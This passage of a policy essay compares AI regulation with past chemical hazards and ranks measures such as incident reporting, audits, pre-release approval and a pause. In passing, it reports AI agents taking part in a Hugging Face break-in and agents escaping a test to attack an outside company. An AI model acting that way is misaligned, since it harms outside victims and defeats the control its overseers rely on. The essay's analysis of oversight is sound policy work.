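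Some of the European cases support Huang. For example, vinyl chloride's makers responded quickly once the cancer evidence was public. Other cases count against him, such as that of the petrol additive MTBE, where engineers neglected what it would do to drinking water. The difference may lie in who suffers when the engineering fails. A faulty chip hurts Nvidia's customers, who will complain and buy elsewhere, but leaded petrol hurt children whose parents had never dealt with the Ethyl Corporation. People who lose their water supply in an AI-assisted cyberattack may not be customers of any AI company either.

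Guest (2026), in *We've been here before!*, draws on the same reports and on the history of tobacco to argue that AI companies are knowingly misleading the public. Her evidence of intent is much weaker than the evidence against the cigarette makers. AI companies have also published some damaging facts about their own products, such as Anthropic's account of hackers using Claude. Her claim about funding is better supported, since technology companies pay for a great deal of research on AI. Casper and colleagues found that a prominent call for "evidence-based" AI policy had 17 authors, five of whom had not disclosed their ties to technology companies. Those undisclosed ties are a reason to check the call's argument carefully, but they don't refute it.

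### AI beside asbestos and lead

The essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* gives the most detailed comparison between AI and chemicals, though it concedes that the comparison is imperfect. The table covers each feature that mattered in the earlier cases separately.

| Feature | Asbestos, lead and similar chemicals | AI | Which way it pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latency | Often decades | Days for a break-in, perhaps years for effects on minds or careers | Waiting for quick harms, early action for slow ones |
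| Known mechanism | Often unclear at first | Clear for cyberattacks, disputed for extinction | Early action on misuse |
| Measurable exposure | Possible with air or blood samples | Companies hold detailed records that outsiders can't see | Early reporting rules |
| Reversibility | Stayed in buildings, soil and bodies | Companies can withdraw a model they host, but not one that others have downloaded | Early action before a model becomes downloadable |
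| Substitutes | Usually available | The previous model, but nothing for discoveries not yet made | Early action on one model, waiting on AI as a whole |
| Speed of change | Much the same product for decades | New models every few months | Early action, under rules that are easy to revise |
| Forgone benefits | Real, but mostly replaceable | Possibly new medicines and much else | Waiting |
| Rivalry | Mainly between companies | Between companies and between states | Waiting for a country acting alone, early action if all are bound |

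The delay before harm appears is a weaker reason to act early on AI than it was on asbestos, because many AI failures show up immediately and developers can learn from them. The exceptions are harms that build up unnoticed. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* gives the example of hiring software that consistently ranks some candidates a little lower. Small disadvantages spread over hundreds of applications may be as damaging as an outright rejection, but they are harder to see, and only somebody with the company's data could find them.

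AI changes so quickly that research results always describe an older product, a version of the "latency lacuna" in asbestos research. The trial of AI help in the biology laboratory used models from mid-2025, and companies had released newer ones before the results appeared. Regulators who wait for complete evidence may therefore never have evidence about the current product.

Rules also go out of date. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security projected that the price of that much computing would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. On that projection, the bill would soon have exempted models as powerful as the ones it was written to cover.

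AI differs most from the chemical cases in the harm that caution could do. Refineries could replace asbestos insulation with mineral wool. But if AI finds treatments for diseases that have none, people who die waiting for it will be like patients who die waiting for a slow drug approval. The size of this loss is as uncertain as the risks of AI.

Rivalry between countries makes precaution harder with AI than it was with CFCs. Some governments fear that falling behind in AI would make them lose a war, which none feared about giving up CFCs. But rivalry between companies is also an argument for regulation. Dina mentions a letter in which more than 1,300 employees of AI labs say that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down on its own. Huang replied that nobody is pushing the labs to ship untested products. If the employees are right, a law that binds every company in its jurisdiction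 would relieve the pressure they put on each other, but not the pressure from companies elsewhere.

AI therefore resembles the chemicals most in who holds the evidence and least in what society would lose from broad restrictions. The analogy supports acting early to obtain information and avoid irreversible steps, but it gives little support to restricting AI as a whole.

### Measures ranked by the cost of a false alarm

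The measures below run from the cheapest to the most expensive if the danger turns out not to exist.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main cost if the danger is not real |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | In force in California, from January 2027 in New York | Staff time |
| Published safety frameworks | In force in California, from January 2027 in New York | Writing them and keeping to them |
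| Outside audits | Illinois, from 2028 | Fees and access to trade secrets |
| Approval before release | Proposed in Congress | Delay to every model covered |
| A pause | Not required by any of these laws | All the progress lost meanwhile, and perhaps the lead over rivals |

California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours and applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). LawAI, a legal research institute, judges that voluntary reports have proved insufficient and also wants governments to have the power to investigate serious incidents. A false alarm under these rules imposes almost no burden. But a reporting deadline doesn't make a company notice a problem sooner, and OpenAI was slow to notice its agents' part in the Hugging Face break-in.

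Both states also make large developers publish safety frameworks that set out how they manage severe risks. This adds little burden because, as Casper and colleagues note, the leading companies had already publicly committed to practices such as risk assessment. The danger is that companies will promise precautions as vague as the "suitable" lifeboats of 1838. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a covered company's annual revenue.

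Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. It takes effect at the start of 2027 and is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Audits are more burdensome because outsiders need access to valuable secrets. Illinois may also face the shortage of independent experts that hampered the steamboat inspectors, since many of the people who understand advanced AI work for the companies that build it or own shares in them. A 1983 US National Academy of Sciences report on chemicals and other health hazards separated estimating a risk from deciding whether it is acceptable. As a safeguard, auditors could estimate the risks and leave the decisions to officials, who answer to voters.

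Requiring approval before release is a much bigger step. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three federal proposals, none of which is law. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require approval before any advanced model is released. Unlike a power to block, an approval rule delays harmless models as well as those that officials suspect. Deadlines and enough reviewers would keep the delay short, as they did for American medicines after 1992. But the FDA's success with thalidomide would be hard to repeat, because the evidence of harm came from countries that were already selling the drug. If every country with advanced AI held a model back, such evidence could come only from tests.

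A pause would have the most serious drawbacks. An open letter called for a six-month pause in March 2023, but none followed. Broughel fears that careful developers would stop while hostile states and criminals carried on. Even if a government later lifted the pause, it might not recover a lost lead. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would let the government require limits on how fast AI's capabilities grow, which might achieve part of the same aim with less serious drawbacks.

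Cheap measures also prevent less harm, which affects how likely a disaster must be to justify them. If an AI disaster would do £100 billion of damage, reporting rules that cost £10 million and prevent 1 per cent of the damage are worthwhile once the disaster is more than 1 per cent likely. A pause that costs £50 billion and prevents all the damage is worthwhile only if the disaster is more than 50 per cent likely. These figures are invented, but there would still be a gap between the two thresholds if the figures changed a lot. The damage from extinction is so large that the same calculation would justify almost any measure, which is the mugging that Broughel describes.

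A government could adopt reporting, published frameworks and audits on present evidence, and decide in advance what findings would justify approval rules or a pause. American officials set no such conditions in advance for the swine flu vaccine. Kolt and colleagues point out that the main AI frameworks do not specify what information should lead to a change in the rules, though they think this flexibility has advantages because nobody can anticipate every contingency. Governments cannot foresee every detail, but they could easily name a few triggers now, such as a second case of agents escaping a test and attacking an outside company.
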